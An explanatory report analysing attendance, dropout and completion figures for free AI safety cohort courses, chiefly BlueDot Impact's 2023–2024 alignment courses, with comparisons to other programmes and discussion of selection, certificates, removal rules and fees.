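# Dropout and completion in free AI safety cohort courses

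## What are these courses, and how many people finish them?

AI safety cohort courses are free courses, mostly online, in which small groups study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and what might reduce them. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that started in Cambridge, England, in August 2022, has published the most detailed figures on its own courses. Many of the people it accepts don't finish, though how many depends a good deal on which point counts as the end.

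The format has changed little since the first courses. Applicants fill in a form with a few open questions. Those who get a place tell BlueDot which hours they have free, and BlueDot puts them in a cohort of about five to ten participants. Each cohort meets regularly with one facilitator, who leads the discussion. For each meeting, participants spend two or three hours on readings and exercises, then discuss the material on a video call, usually for two hours. The courses are free, so participants lose no money by leaving.

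### From a reading group to a 25-hour course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss papers. Newcomers without the background tended not to come back. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a structured curriculum, and EA Cambridge built a programme around it. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) In summer 2021 the programme took 168 participants and 28 facilitators through seven weekly discussions, with an optional four-week project afterwards. By the organisers' count, about 120 participants (71%) came to at least three-quarters of the discussions, but attendance in a few cohorts fell to zero.

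The same team then ran the courses under the name BlueDot Impact, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the call for applicants to the February to April 2023 round. By 2024 the standard course had two parts. In the learning phase, which lasted about eight weeks, participants did the readings and met to discuss them. In the project phase, which lasted about four more, they worked on their own projects and checked in with a cohort once a week. BlueDot Impact asked applicants for at least five hours a week throughout, or about sixty hours or more in total, according to *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?*

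The current courses are much shorter. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* page lists 25 hours, over either five days or five weeks, for the course most people now take first. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The technical course takes about 30 hours, according to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* page. In July 2026 BlueDot still described its governance course as 25 hours, but the *Frontier AI Governance* page now lists 40.

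BlueDot also offers a technical project sprint as a separate 30-hour course, which people take after the technical course. The published dropout figures come from courses more than twice as long as AGI Strategy. Dropout in those courses was worst during a project phase, which AGI Strategy doesn't have.

### What counts as finishing

Nobody really knows how many people finished the early courses. BlueDot Impact later admitted that it wasn't tracking attendance at the start of 2023 and that participants' own reports were patchy. During the year it built video-call software that recorded who joined, so its first reliable attendance figures are from that autumn.

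Even with good records, completion can be defined in several ways. In *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones of BlueDot described two ways to earn a certificate that spring (Jones, 2024). Participants could attend almost all the learning sessions, or attend most of them and submit a project of moderate or high quality. A participant could therefore skip the whole project phase and still get a certificate. BlueDot settled these criteria so late that they can't have motivated many people.

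The governance course of the same year also gave participants a "certificate of completion" after the taught phase, with four weeks of the course still to go, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* page. The self-paced introductory course has no cohort, and participants get the certificate by doing every exercise. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* page reports 3,245 such graduates.

The page for AGI Strategy, a current cohort course, offers a certificate to participants who "complete the course" without defining completion. BlueDot's July 2026 summary of its courses mentions an attendance policy but no minimum number of sessions. The *Policies* page on BlueDot Impact's older course site required participants to attend every week and to join another cohort's discussion if they couldn't make their own. Anyone who didn't comply risked a written warning or, "in very rare cases", removal.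 That page didn't set a threshold for completion either.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* page lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people "trained" in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026, but it is unclear whether these figures include people who dropped out. In its review of 2023, BlueDot claimed over 2,000 graduates since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the page because it exceeds the 2022 and 2023 figures combined.

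BlueDot Impact's home page makes a similarly vague claim that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 such programmes and pointed out that BlueDot gives no denominator, method or definition of an impactful role for this figure. A quarter of graduates could be a far smaller share of the people who started.

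### A hundred people in March 2024

The fullest record is of the AI Alignment course that began in March 2024. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Of 100 confirmed participants, who had accepted their place by sending in the times they could attend, 93 attended the introductory icebreaker meeting. Later, 74 attended the last learning session, 54 the first project session and 39 the last one, and 36 submitted a project (Jones, 2024, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*).

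About 15 submitted a project that BlueDot rated high-quality. This measures achievement more than completion. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes the standard as new, well-communicated work that is directly relevant to AI safety and that other people could use.

The stretches between these points differ in length, so it helps to turn the losses into weekly rates.

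| Stretch of the course | Attendance | Points lost per weekly session | Share of remaining attendance lost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icebreaker to last learning session (7 steps) | 93% → 74% | 2.7 | 3% |
| Last learning session to first project session (1 step) | 74% → 54% | 20 | 27% |
| First to last project session (3 steps) | 54% → 39% | 5 | 10% |

Attendance fell by 54 percentage points between the icebreaker and the final session, with 20 of those points lost between the last learning session and the first project session. Attendance had nearly levelled off before then, at 75% in the sixth session and 74% in the seventh, so the drop doesn't look like a continuation of the earlier gradual decline. Participants also moved into new cohorts for the project phase, often at new times. Among people who came to the first project session, attendance then fell about three times as fast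 per week as it had in the learning phase.

These figures may not track one shrinking group, because people could miss a session and still be on the course. Someone could miss session 7 and come back for session 8, for example. Jones notes that several participants met their facilitator one to one during the project phase instead of joining the cohort, and that others came only to some sessions because they wanted the time for their projects. The 36 with a project may therefore include some who weren't among the 39 at the last session. Jones also expected late submissions to add another one to three points.

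The denominators may also differ. The 93% is a share of confirmed participants, while the other figures are shares of "participants", and Jones doesn't say whether those include no-shows (people who never attend a session) or people BlueDot removed for absence during the course. If the later percentages exclude everyone who missed the icebreaker, then only about 69 of the original 100 would have reached the last learning session, 36 would have reached the last project session, and 33 would have submitted, though the shape of the curve would be the same.

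There is slight evidence that the percentages are calculated from different totals. In the retrospective on applicants, Jones reports that 14% of the top-rated applicants and 12% of everyone else on the course produced high-quality projects. The combined rate must be between 12% and 14%, which doesn't match the 15% figure. Late submissions or a different count of who was on the course might explain the difference.

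Two other figures from the same retrospective are easy to confuse with completion. About 30% of participants were "highly engaged", BlueDot's label for people who missed at most one session, so fewer people attended steadily than submitted a project. Jones also mentions an average "drop-out rate" of 17% without defining it. That figure must measure something narrower than absence at the end of the course, possibly formal withdrawals, removals or both, because 26% were absent from the last learning session and 61% from the last project session.

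### Other BlueDot courses

Three more courses have comparable figures, which come from Jones for the two 2023 courses and from BlueDot Impact's review for the June 2024 course. The last column divides project submissions by attendance at the last learning session. This roughly measures how well each course got people who stayed through the learning phase to submit a project.

| Course | Last learning session | Last project session | Submitted a project | Projects per 100 at last learning session |
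|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment, early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | no figure | 17% | 39 |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 35% | 25% | 40 |
| AI Alignment, March 2024 | 74% (or 71%) | 39% | 36% | 49 |
| AI Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | no figure | 50% | 75 |

The rise in the second column from 44% to 74%, about two-thirds in a year, is not reliable evidence that BlueDot improved its retention by that much. Jones calls the 44% a best estimate, and says in the retrospective on systems, published the same day, that BlueDot has no attendance data for an earlier alignment course to compare against. The Pandemics course is a better baseline because the software was recording attendance by then. Its retention was 62%, still lower than the March course's, but it was a pilot on another subject, for 100 professionals in medicine, public health and synthetic biology.

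Project submission figures are probably more reliable, because a submitted project leaves a file even if nobody took attendance. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% to 36% to 50% over three alignment courses. BlueDot rated 56% of the June projects high-quality, up from 42% in March, which means 28% of June participants produced a high-quality project. June's learning phase did slightly worse than March's, so the gain came entirely after that phase. BlueDot tentatively credits changes it had made to the project phase.

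It's unclear how much worse June's learning phase did than March's, because BlueDot's two reviews give different attendance figures for March. Attendance at the last learning session was 67% in June. Jones put the March figure at 74%, but the June review gives it as 71% and doesn't explain the change, so attendance fell by either seven points or four. BlueDot thinks the fall may be due to the June course having one more learning session. The three-point disagreement about the same session suggests that differences of that size between any of these figures aren't reliable.

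BlueDot does not appear to have published attendance or completion rates for any of its 2025 or 2026 courses. The June 2024 review is the latest.

### Are these rates high?

Jones thought the March attendance of 74% was excellent, and compared it with completion rates for open online courses, which anyone can join. By Jones's account, those rates are usually 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week ones.

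Much of that gap comes from when each course starts counting participants. An open online course counts everyone who enrols, and people can enrol in seconds without intending to finish. BlueDot counts only people who have written an application, been accepted and sent in a timetable, and most of those who were merely curious have dropped out by then.

A hypothetical acceptance rate shows how much selecting applicants could matter. Jones gives acceptance rates only for particular groups, from 14% of applicants who came through LinkedIn advertisements to 63% of those from the web forum LessWrong. If BlueDot accepted one applicant in three overall, the 36 projects per 100 participants would be 12 per 100 applicants, which is within the range for eight-week open courses. This calculation is a bit harsh on BlueDot because it counts rejected applicants as dropouts, and even they showed more interest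 than someone who clicked to enroll.

The definitions of completion also differ. Completing an open course generally means doing the work, while the 74% includes anyone who attended only one meeting. The 36% who submitted a project would be a closer comparison.

Jones's other comparison, with university tutorials, is less flattering and probably more useful. Tutorial attendance is usually about 30% to 60%. University students, like the course's participants, have been through a selection process, so the two groups' starting points are more alike. However, attendance in a typical week isn't the same as attendance at the end. By the tutorial standard, attendance in March's learning phase was good, and the 39% at its last project session was ordinary.

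### The German courses

AIS Collab Germany runs a similar programme of weekly discussion groups, mostly online, for students and professionals who are new to the subject. It accepts nearly everyone who applies. It reports that 55 of its 118 applicants in winter 2023, or 47%, never came to a session. In summer 2024 it accepted 82 of 83 applicants and 60 attended at least once, so about 27% of those accepted never came. By comparison, 7% of confirmed participants in BlueDot's March 2024 course did not attend even the icebreaker.

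Weekly attendance in the winter course fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week. In the summer course it started near 78%, fell to about 38% in weeks six and seven, and recovered to about 48% at the end. These must be percentages of the people who came at least once, because 90% of the 118 winter applicants would be more people than ever attended. Roughly 21% of all winter applicants attended in week eight.

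The organisers counted 30 "successful" completions in the winter and 38 in the summer. That is 48% and 63% of the people who attended at least one session, or 25% and 46% of all applicants. They don't define "successful", but it can't mean attending the final session, since both numbers are higher than final attendance. Fewer than five people did a project in the first course, and two did in the second.

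The programme then grew quickly. In spring 2025 it had 372 applicants, accepted 312 and assigned 236 to groups. The organisers count those 236 as active participants, 76% of the people accepted, and present this as an improvement on 73% in summer 2024. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the summer figure counted people who had attended. The entries for attendance and completion are still blank.

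## Who leaves, and why?

Students leave more often than people with jobs. Jones found that professionals on BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course attended an average of 7.6 of about twelve sessions, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for high-schoolers. It's much harder to say why people leave, because organisers hear mostly from those who stay.

### Students and professionals

Those averages include no-shows. For two of the groups, Jones also gives the average without no-shows, so we can estimate from the two averages how many people in each group never came.

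| Career stage | Sessions attended | Same, excluding no-shows | Implied no-shows | Absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 8.5 | 11% | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 7.6 | 22% | 3.2 |
| High-schoolers | 4.5 | no figure | no figure | 3.4 |

Professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions counting no-shows and 8.5 excluding them, which implies that about 11% never attended. The same calculation gives about 22% for undergraduates. Professionals averaged 1.7 more sessions than undergraduates counting no-shows and 0.9 more excluding them, so no-shows explain roughly half of the gap. The rest is because undergraduates who started the course attended fewer sessions than professionals who started.

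These no-show rates are too high to fit Jones's figure that 93% of confirmed participants attended the icebreaker, which leaves at most 7% as no-shows. Jones probably calculated the no-show rates from everyone BlueDot accepted, including people who never submitted their availability. If so, part of the undergraduates' shortfall arose before the course began.

The absences column counts sessions people missed while still on the course. Attendances and absences add up to about 9.4 timetabled sessions per professional and 9.1 per undergraduate. So undergraduates stayed enrolled almost as long as professionals, but missed about 35% of their sessions, compared with 19% for professionals. These figures are approximate because Jones's note on absences is contradictory about sessions made up with another cohort.

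Jones suggests some possible reasons why professionals do better. Most work standard hours, while undergraduates' schedules change from term to term and week to week. Professionals who choose an online course may also be more serious about it than the average undergraduate, and they have more practice at turning up on time. These are conjectures, though BlueDot had seen similar problems with undergraduates on its Pandemics course. Irregular schedules would explain missed sessions better than they would explain never attending.

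The high-schoolers did badly even though BlueDot set a very high bar for them and tried to select for commitment. There were only a few, though, and a couple submitted reasonable projects. Age alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because most teenagers finish Leaf's five-week online courses, one of which is about AI. According to *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort*, 87% of its 368 participants earned certificates, up from 68% in the previous round. Leaf chose them from 3,901 applicants, and more than half of the families paid something. AI Safety Collab, a free introductory programme for local groups, had 54% completion in recent cohorts, according to *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*.

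### How people found the course

Jones also compared drop-out rates by how participants had heard of the March course. The average rate was 17%. The rate was 7% for people who came through ordinary search results, 9% for those from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and 33% for those from LinkedIn advertisements.

Jones warns that there were relatively few LinkedIn participants, and the Rational Animations group looks small too. Its 9% drop-out rate and 45% rate of high engagement would fit a group of eleven with one dropout and five highly engaged members. In a group that size, a second dropout would have raised the drop-out rate to 18%, slightly above average. Both rates were 33% for the LinkedIn group, which would fit a group as small as three.

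That spring, a bug in BlueDot's software removed some participants who should have stayed, and Jones doesn't say whether the drop-out rates include them. The LinkedIn figure is weak evidence that people who arrive through advertisements are less committed, especially since they were about as likely as everyone else to be highly engaged.

### What people who left gave as reasons

The best evidence from leavers comes from Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a more demanding ten-week online course that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran in summer 2022. The students, mostly undergraduates, received a stipend, and the organisers asked them for 30 to 40 hours a week. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports 63 graduates and 41 dropouts, and lists the dropouts' reasons for leaving, of which some had more than one.

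| Reason for leaving | Students (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend the time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Plagiarism | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confused by staff's messages about expectations | 2 |
| Unspecified | 6 |

Every student had ticked a box to confirm that they had the required hours, but many later told Woodside that they had thought the figure was exaggerated. Woodside thought that being blunter about the workload would have prevented much of the attrition, but the two most common reasons for leaving had more to do with the students' lives than with the course. A course that takes five hours a week should lose fewer people to a family crisis or a summer job, so these proportions may not apply to BlueDot.

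Women were much more likely to leave. Woodside estimated their odds of dropping out at 5.5 times men's, with a wide 80% interval of 2.6 to 12. Women cited personal, family or health reasons and other commitments more often than men. Jones gives no breakdown by gender for BlueDot's course, so it's unclear whether the same is true there.

### Workload, difficulty and faults

Competing work probably explains much of the dropout from BlueDot Impact's courses. When BlueDot interviewed participants in its June 2024 alignment course, almost all of them were already very busy. One had been sending the facilitator questions before each session and stopped as work pressures grew. But all of the interviewees had completed the learning phase. If people who stay are also very busy, competing work can't fully explain why others leave.

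BlueDot also underestimated how long the reading took, particularly the technical reading. In the March end-of-course survey, 3% of responses included complaints about the intensity of the content or the time estimates, according to Jones. Better estimates probably wouldn't reduce dropout much. Participants in AIS Collab Germany reported about 135 minutes of preparation a week in winter 2023, within the two to three hours they had been told to expect, but weekly attendance still fell by more than half.

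In autumn 2022, the Harvard and MIT student groups ran an introductory course with no homework, in which participants did all the reading during two-hour meetings. About 130 people enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* near the end of the term. Reading load can't be the main reason more than half left, unless the longer meetings were as hard to fit in as homework.

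Difficult material seems a weak explanation for dropout. On BlueDot's June course, the week on mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) drew the most complaints, and several participants found the readings very tricky, but BlueDot Impact reports that it also had the highest resource ratings of any week. Many of the Harvard and MIT participants named recent interpretability work as their favourite part, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left, so some people may have quit before reaching what they would have liked best. In the summer programme, Woodside found no significant link between dropping out and earlier courses in mathematics or machine learning, though with only about a hundred students a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

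Software faults were the most common complaint in the March survey, at 16% of responses. Participants lost exercise answers they had submitted, and pages sometimes failed to load just before a session. The June course had similar faults. The people who complained had mostly put up with the faults, and BlueDot has no figures on whether anyone left because of them.

The evidence that projects put people off is a little stronger, because attendance on the March course fell most sharply as the project phase began, although BlueDot also reshuffled the cohorts at that point. Facilitators often thought the suggested ideas were too ambitious for newcomers, so that projects overran and may have discouraged people. In June some participants and a facilitator said 20 hours was too short for a substantial project, and that several of BlueDot's examples would take a beginner longer than that. Even before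 they started, participants worried about finding a good idea, and one feared the project had to involve machine-learning engineering, which it didn't.

The timing of university terms probably affects dropout as well, but the evidence is mostly organisers' guesses. The MIT group lost significantly more people than the Harvard one. Its organisers suggested several reasons: it had started late in the term, it had no office, fewer groups of friends had joined together, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. They didn't publish separate figures for the two universities, so there's no way to tell how much the late start mattered. BlueDot's March course would have run into exam season at many universities, but BlueDot hasn't published attendance by week and career stage, which would show whether undergraduates left then.

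### How one departure leads to another

Dropout can also cause more dropout. Attendance fell unevenly on BlueDot's June 2024 course, and some cohorts became so small that BlueDot disbanded them. It split up the remaining members or moved them to new times, which frustrated some participants and facilitators. In one case, BlueDot gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no option to continue.

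A cohort can shrink this far by chance alone. Suppose eight people each decide independently whether to attend. If each comes 74% of the time, the attendance at the end of March's learning phase, three or fewer will turn up in about 3% of weeks. At 54%, the attendance at the first project session, that rises to about 28%. A moderate fall in average attendance can therefore leave many more cohorts with too few people for a good discussion.

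The people who do turn up then have less reason to come back. Most of the June interviewees said learning in a group helped keep them going, and one was disappointed when their cohort shrank. In the March survey, 2% of responses mentioned poor attendance by others, including one from someone whose cohort had only two or three regulars. Disbanding such a cohort gives its members a fuller discussion, but often at a less convenient time and among strangers. Disbanding may save more participants than it loses, but BlueDot hasn't reported how many of the people it moved went on to finish.

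### The people who didn't reply

BlueDot sent the March survey, with a reminder, to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out early, but Jones doesn't say how many of those early dropouts replied. It also invited several dropouts from the June course to interviews, and none responded. In Germany, 18 of 63 active participants answered the winter survey and 8 of 60 answered the summer one. More people than that completed each course, so it's possible that no one who left answered.

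This makes the percentages above a poor guide to why people left. A fault that made everyone it affected drop out wouldn't appear in the results if none of them answered the survey, while a fault that only annoyed people would appear near the top. The 16% for software and 3% for workload therefore don't mean that software drove out five times as many people as workload did.

No one who left a BlueDot course seems to have published a first-hand account. The reflections in *Thread: Reflections on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course?*, a 2023 forum discussion, all appear to come from people who finished. The closest evidence is a second-hand remark in *Running a project based intro fellowship*, where the organiser of an introductory effective altruism course reports that someone who dropped out had found it too much like an ordinary reading group. This resembles the MIT organisers' guess about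 their own students, but it describes only one person.

### Is leaving a failure?

Some of the strongest participants in the March course told BlueDot that they didn't need to do a project because their jobs already involved similar work. A couple of others, including people in senior roles, prioritized other AI safety work. One participant in national security did a project at work and couldn't share it. All of these people would lower the course's project submission rate.

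PhD students had the highest rate of high-quality projects of any career stage, at 27%, while postdocs and professors had the lowest, at 6%. The postdocs and professors may have had less free time, or less use for a beginner's project. Either seems more likely than professors being less capable of research.

People can also leave because they've learned that the subject isn't for them. Woodside writes that some graduates of the summer programme became less keen on AI safety research, and that this isn't necessarily bad if they had joined to find out whether it suited them.

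No-shows are harder to excuse because the number of facilitators usually limited how many places BlueDot could offer, so a person who never came may have taken a place from someone who would have attended. Unannounced absences also weaken the discussion for the rest of the cohort. Someone who attends the whole learning phase but skips the project has had most of the teaching and done little harm to anyone else. A single dropout rate combines these cases, so it is a poor measure of whether the course failed.

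Participants' later work would be a better measure, and BlueDot Impact has tried to track it. In May 2024 it published a follow-up by Dewi Erwan of its 2022 alignment course, which had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Erwan estimated from their applications that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Online profiles and a survey suggested that by early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, which BlueDot gives as 37%.

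This doesn't show that the course caused the rise. People who apply for a course on AI safety are more likely than most to go on to work on it, and BlueDot says the field had far more openings in 2024 than in 2022. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them start sooner. It credits the course with changing the direction of most of the other 20, who make up about 6% of everyone offered a place.

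A comparison group would show how many similar people made the same move without taking the course. The 108 rejected applicants would be an imperfect comparison group, since BlueDot presumably turned down the weaker candidates. However, the follow-up doesn't cover the rejected applicants.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes an introductory course run by a student group at the University of British Columbia. Participants rated their intention to pursue a career reducing global catastrophic risks after the first session and again after the last. An organiser had hoped that hearing strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to turn many students towards such careers, but the ratings suggested it was not. Dropouts would have missed the second rating, so if the less interested students were the ones who left, the results would tend to make the course look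 more effective than it was.

BlueDot's follow-up can't show the value of finishing either. The 342 include everyone offered a place, so some of the 123 may have dropped out or never attended. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so it can't separate the people who finished from those who left. Even with good records, a higher rate among finishers might only mean that people more determined to work on AI safety were more likely to keep attending.

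## Do stricter selection and commitment rules keep people in?

On BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, the top-rated applicants were no more likely than the others to keep coming, so admitting only them probably wouldn't have raised attendance. A new rule for removing absent participants had no clear benefit either, though a software fault spoiled the test.

### What the ratings predicted

BlueDot scored each application on several metrics, relying mostly on three open questions. Reviewers then combined the scores with their own judgement into a rating from "strong no" to "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted people rated "weak yes" or higher and some rated "neutral", who made up a quarter of the course. Jones later compared the "strong yes" group with everyone else.

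| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Everyone else on the course |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged (missed at most one session) | 28% | 30% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Singled out by a facilitator as promising | 11% | 5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the ratings were unrelated to the outcome, a gap at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. Even this result is weak evidence, because three independent comparisons have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck. It is also the least informative about persistence, because facilitators were picking out people who seemed promising, much the same judgement the reviewers had already made.

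Jones saw some predictive power in the ratings because "neutral" applicants made up 20% of the participants BlueDot considered strong, compared with 25% of the whole course. But anyone rated "strong yes" automatically counted as a strong participant, so the neutral share of that group would have been low even if the ratings predicted nothing.

Jones's explanation, based on interviews, is that two effects cancel out. The top-rated applicants were often keener to learn and to get into AI safety, but also busier, and many had senior jobs or a lot of other commitments. This is plausible, but Jones offers no measure of how busy anyone was.

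We should also expect a weak relationship because BlueDot only sees the attendance of people it accepts. Suppose 5% of "strong no" applicants would have been highly engaged, 15% of "weak no" applicants, and 30% of everyone rated higher. The ratings would then be quite good at screening out people who wouldn't attend, but a comparison among accepted applicants would show no difference between ratings. The "neutral" applicants who got in also weren't typical, because something tipped the decision in their favour. If it was obvious enthusiasm, they may have attended better than their rating would suggest.

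The March figures only suggest that selecting more strictly among the people BlueDot was already accepting wouldn't have improved attendance. They can't show whether having an admissions bar helps.

### Changes to selection

Jones planned to favour professionals and PhD students over undergraduates in the next round. High-schoolers would probably have to answer extra questions or commit to the course more explicitly, and writing would count in borderline cases.

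The preference for professionals has the best support, since they attended the most sessions. The preference for PhD students is based on their projects, and Jones gives no attendance figures for them. The evidence for selecting for clear writing is weaker. All the strong participants' applications that Jones reviewed were clear, but participants could count as strong by producing a high-quality project, and project quality was judged partly on clear communication.

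Jones found other predictors that BlueDot chose not to use. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with GDP per head above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones thought filtering by country would be unfair and preferred to deal with possible causes, such as poor internet connections. How people had heard of the course also seemed to predict project quality better than the ratings did. Among participants who had found the course through LessWrong, 30% produced high-quality projects, compared with 16% of those who came through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, though the LessWrong group may have been small.

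Stricter selection also turns away good applicants. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them, because they had the skills and now seemed to be working in AI safety or seriously trying to. Jones doesn't say how many. When a shortage of facilitators limits places, BlueDot has to reject some applicants anyway, and better criteria only change which ones. When it has places to spare, rejecting a good applicant is a loss with little benefit to offset it.

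BlueDot also considered setting a much higher bar by admitting only people who were already strong in critical thinking, written communication and research taste (the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones) (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). Relatively few applicants would have qualified, and BlueDot would have had to change the course considerably to suit them.

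Nobody outside BlueDot can tell whether the planned changes helped. Jones published the plan in July 2024, after applications for the June course had closed, so the October course was probably the first it could fully affect. BlueDot hasn't published attendance figures for that course.

There's some reason to doubt that stricter rules would help much, because BlueDot Impact seems to select mainly for purpose, while many people leave for lack of time. According to its *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*, 54% of the people rejected from the June 2024 course had described too vague a path to impact, and 35% had misunderstood what the course was for. The same two problems were the most common among people rejected from its governance course that year, at 37% and 32%. Neither analysis has a category for whether applicants had enough free time, which even someone with an excellent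 plan for a career in AI safety may lack.

Selection is still strict in 2026. BlueDot Impact says in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that it rejects more than half of applicants. It wants people who are already taking action, and treats the effort in an application as evidence of how someone will behave in a discussion. It has turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications.

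For the technical course, BlueDot Impact also looks for some background in machine learning and evidence of commitment, such as having set aside time or money to move into AI safety. That example comes closer to testing whether a person will have time for the course.

Effort and clear writing are weaker evidence than they were in 2024, because an applicant can now get a language model to write a long, clear application in a minute. BlueDot also uses a language model to score applications. It had started doing so by mid-2024, while people still made the decisions. In a pilot, the model scored applicants as accurately as human reviewers did, according to Jones. Using the model should save work, but it won't improve attendance if the human scores didn't predict attendance.

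### Confirming a place

The March 2024 course was the first in which applicants confirmed their place by submitting their availability. Most did so by the deadline. Some listed only one-hour blocks, which were too short for a two-hour session, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer ones.

The form's main benefit is probably that it screens out people who were never going to come. Many of the no-shows in Jones's averages probably never sent in their times, and if so, the form screened them out before BlueDot assigned anyone to a cohort. This improves the later attendance figures and stops cohorts from starting with empty seats, but it doesn't help keep people in the course once they have started.

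BlueDot has also shortened the wait before courses begin, which gives people less time to get a new job or lose interest. The first discussion came 20 days after applications closed in February 2024 and 15 days after they closed in June. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track* set a Thursday deadline for a five-day governance course that started the following Monday in early 2025. BlueDot hasn't reported whether no-shows fell.

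### Certificates

The certificate rule for the five-day governance course was clear from the start, unlike the March 2024 criteria. Participants had to attend all five discussions and do the independent work. Other organisers are more lenient. The Centre for Effective Altruism requires attendance at six of eight sessions and an exit survey for one of its programmes, and AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* gives 80% attendance as a common requirement for courses that use its textbook.

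If a certificate requires perfect attendance, anyone who misses one session has one less reason to attend the rest. Under a six-of-eight rule, participants can miss two sessions and still earn the certificate. None of these organisers has published completion rates under different rules, so it's unclear how much this affects completion. Certificates probably matter least to people in senior jobs, who don't need one.

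### Removing people who stop coming

In March 2024 BlueDot began automatically removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Before that, its staff removed people by hand, and not very often.

Jones looked for an effect in the project phase. Many people stopped coming when that phase began, so the rule should have removed them after two missed sessions. Recorded absences should then have fallen sharply in the third session, but they fell by only 3%. But Jones suspected that the bug that wrongly removed some participants had also left in some who should have been removed, and BlueDot had no earlier attendance data for comparison. The trial is therefore very weak evidence of how a working version of the rule would perform.

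Even a working version of the rule could make attendance figures misleading. If three members of an eight-person cohort have stopped coming, attendance is 63%. Removing those three raises it to 100%, although the same five people are on the call. BlueDot heard from very few of the people it had removed correctly, which suggests that most of them had already stopped taking part. The rule would still help staff see how small a cohort had become. But it would improve retention only if it persuaded people to attend who otherwise wouldn't have, and there's no evidence that it did.

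Removing people after two absences in a row is also a crude rule. If absences fell at random over nine sessions, it would remove about 57% of people who missed sessions at the undergraduates' rate of 35%. It would also remove about 23% of those who missed them at the professionals' rate of 19%, even though they attend about four sessions out of five.

Strict rules can also drive people out. In Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a full-time summer course in 2022, Woodside was at first reluctant to extend deadlines except for reasons such as illness. Students who fell behind asked for an extension anyway, dropped out or plagiarized, and Woodside suspects that some left because they assumed they wouldn't get an extension. The organisers later let everyone skip two assignments. Without this change, about six of the 63 graduates probably wouldn't have finished in time. Woodside advised future courses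 to give every student some late days to use for any reason.

### Experiments in open online courses

No controlled trial has tested any of BlueDot's rules. The most similar experiments are in open online courses, where researchers can randomly assign students to different treatments.

Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, tested three software tools in an online course. The first was a commitment device that let students set limits in advance on their time on distracting websites. The second alerted students when they were getting distracted, and the third let them block distracting sites when they went to the course website. Students offered the commitment device spent 24% more time on the course than the control group and were 40% more likely to complete it. The other two tools had no detectable effect.

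That is a large effect in relative terms, but few people finish open courses. If 10% would have completed the course anyway, a 40% increase raises that to 14%. The device also targeted distraction at the computer, which isn't the main problem for someone whose job now takes up their evenings.

Kizilcec, Reich, Yeomans and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test, described in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, with about a quarter of a million students on 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Some students got prompts to plan when and where they would do their coursework. The prompts raised engagement in the first few weeks but not final completion. Earlier trials on a handful of courses had found much bigger benefits, so Patterson's result, which comes from a single course, might also shrink if tested on more courses.

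Like a planning prompt, BlueDot's availability form makes people think about which hours they have free. It also turns those hours into an appointment with a group, which the planning prompts did not do, so it might work better than they did. However, the large trial is a reason not to expect much from planning alone.

### Would people stay if they paid?

A common explanation for dropout is that people don't value what they get for nothing. BlueDot considered charging in 2024, mainly to depend less on grants and to check that participants valued the courses. Jones interviewed applicants and past participants about prices and decided against it. Past participants said they would have paid much more than they'd have guessed before the course, while most applicants named far lower sums. Among applicants, the price below which they would distrust the course ranged from $10 to $500, and the most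 they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000, so a price that reassured one person would put off another. Several potentially very strong participants, often civil servants or students, said cost would stop them from taking part.

In early 2025 BlueDot let participants on the five-day governance course pay what they liked at the end. This couldn't have kept anyone in, because the people who left never reached the point of paying.

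A fee also gives people less reason to stay than it seems to, because the money is gone whether or not they attend. Paying may make them feel they ought to get their money's worth. A fee will discourage people who are only mildly interested from signing up, but this selects for willingness and ability to pay.

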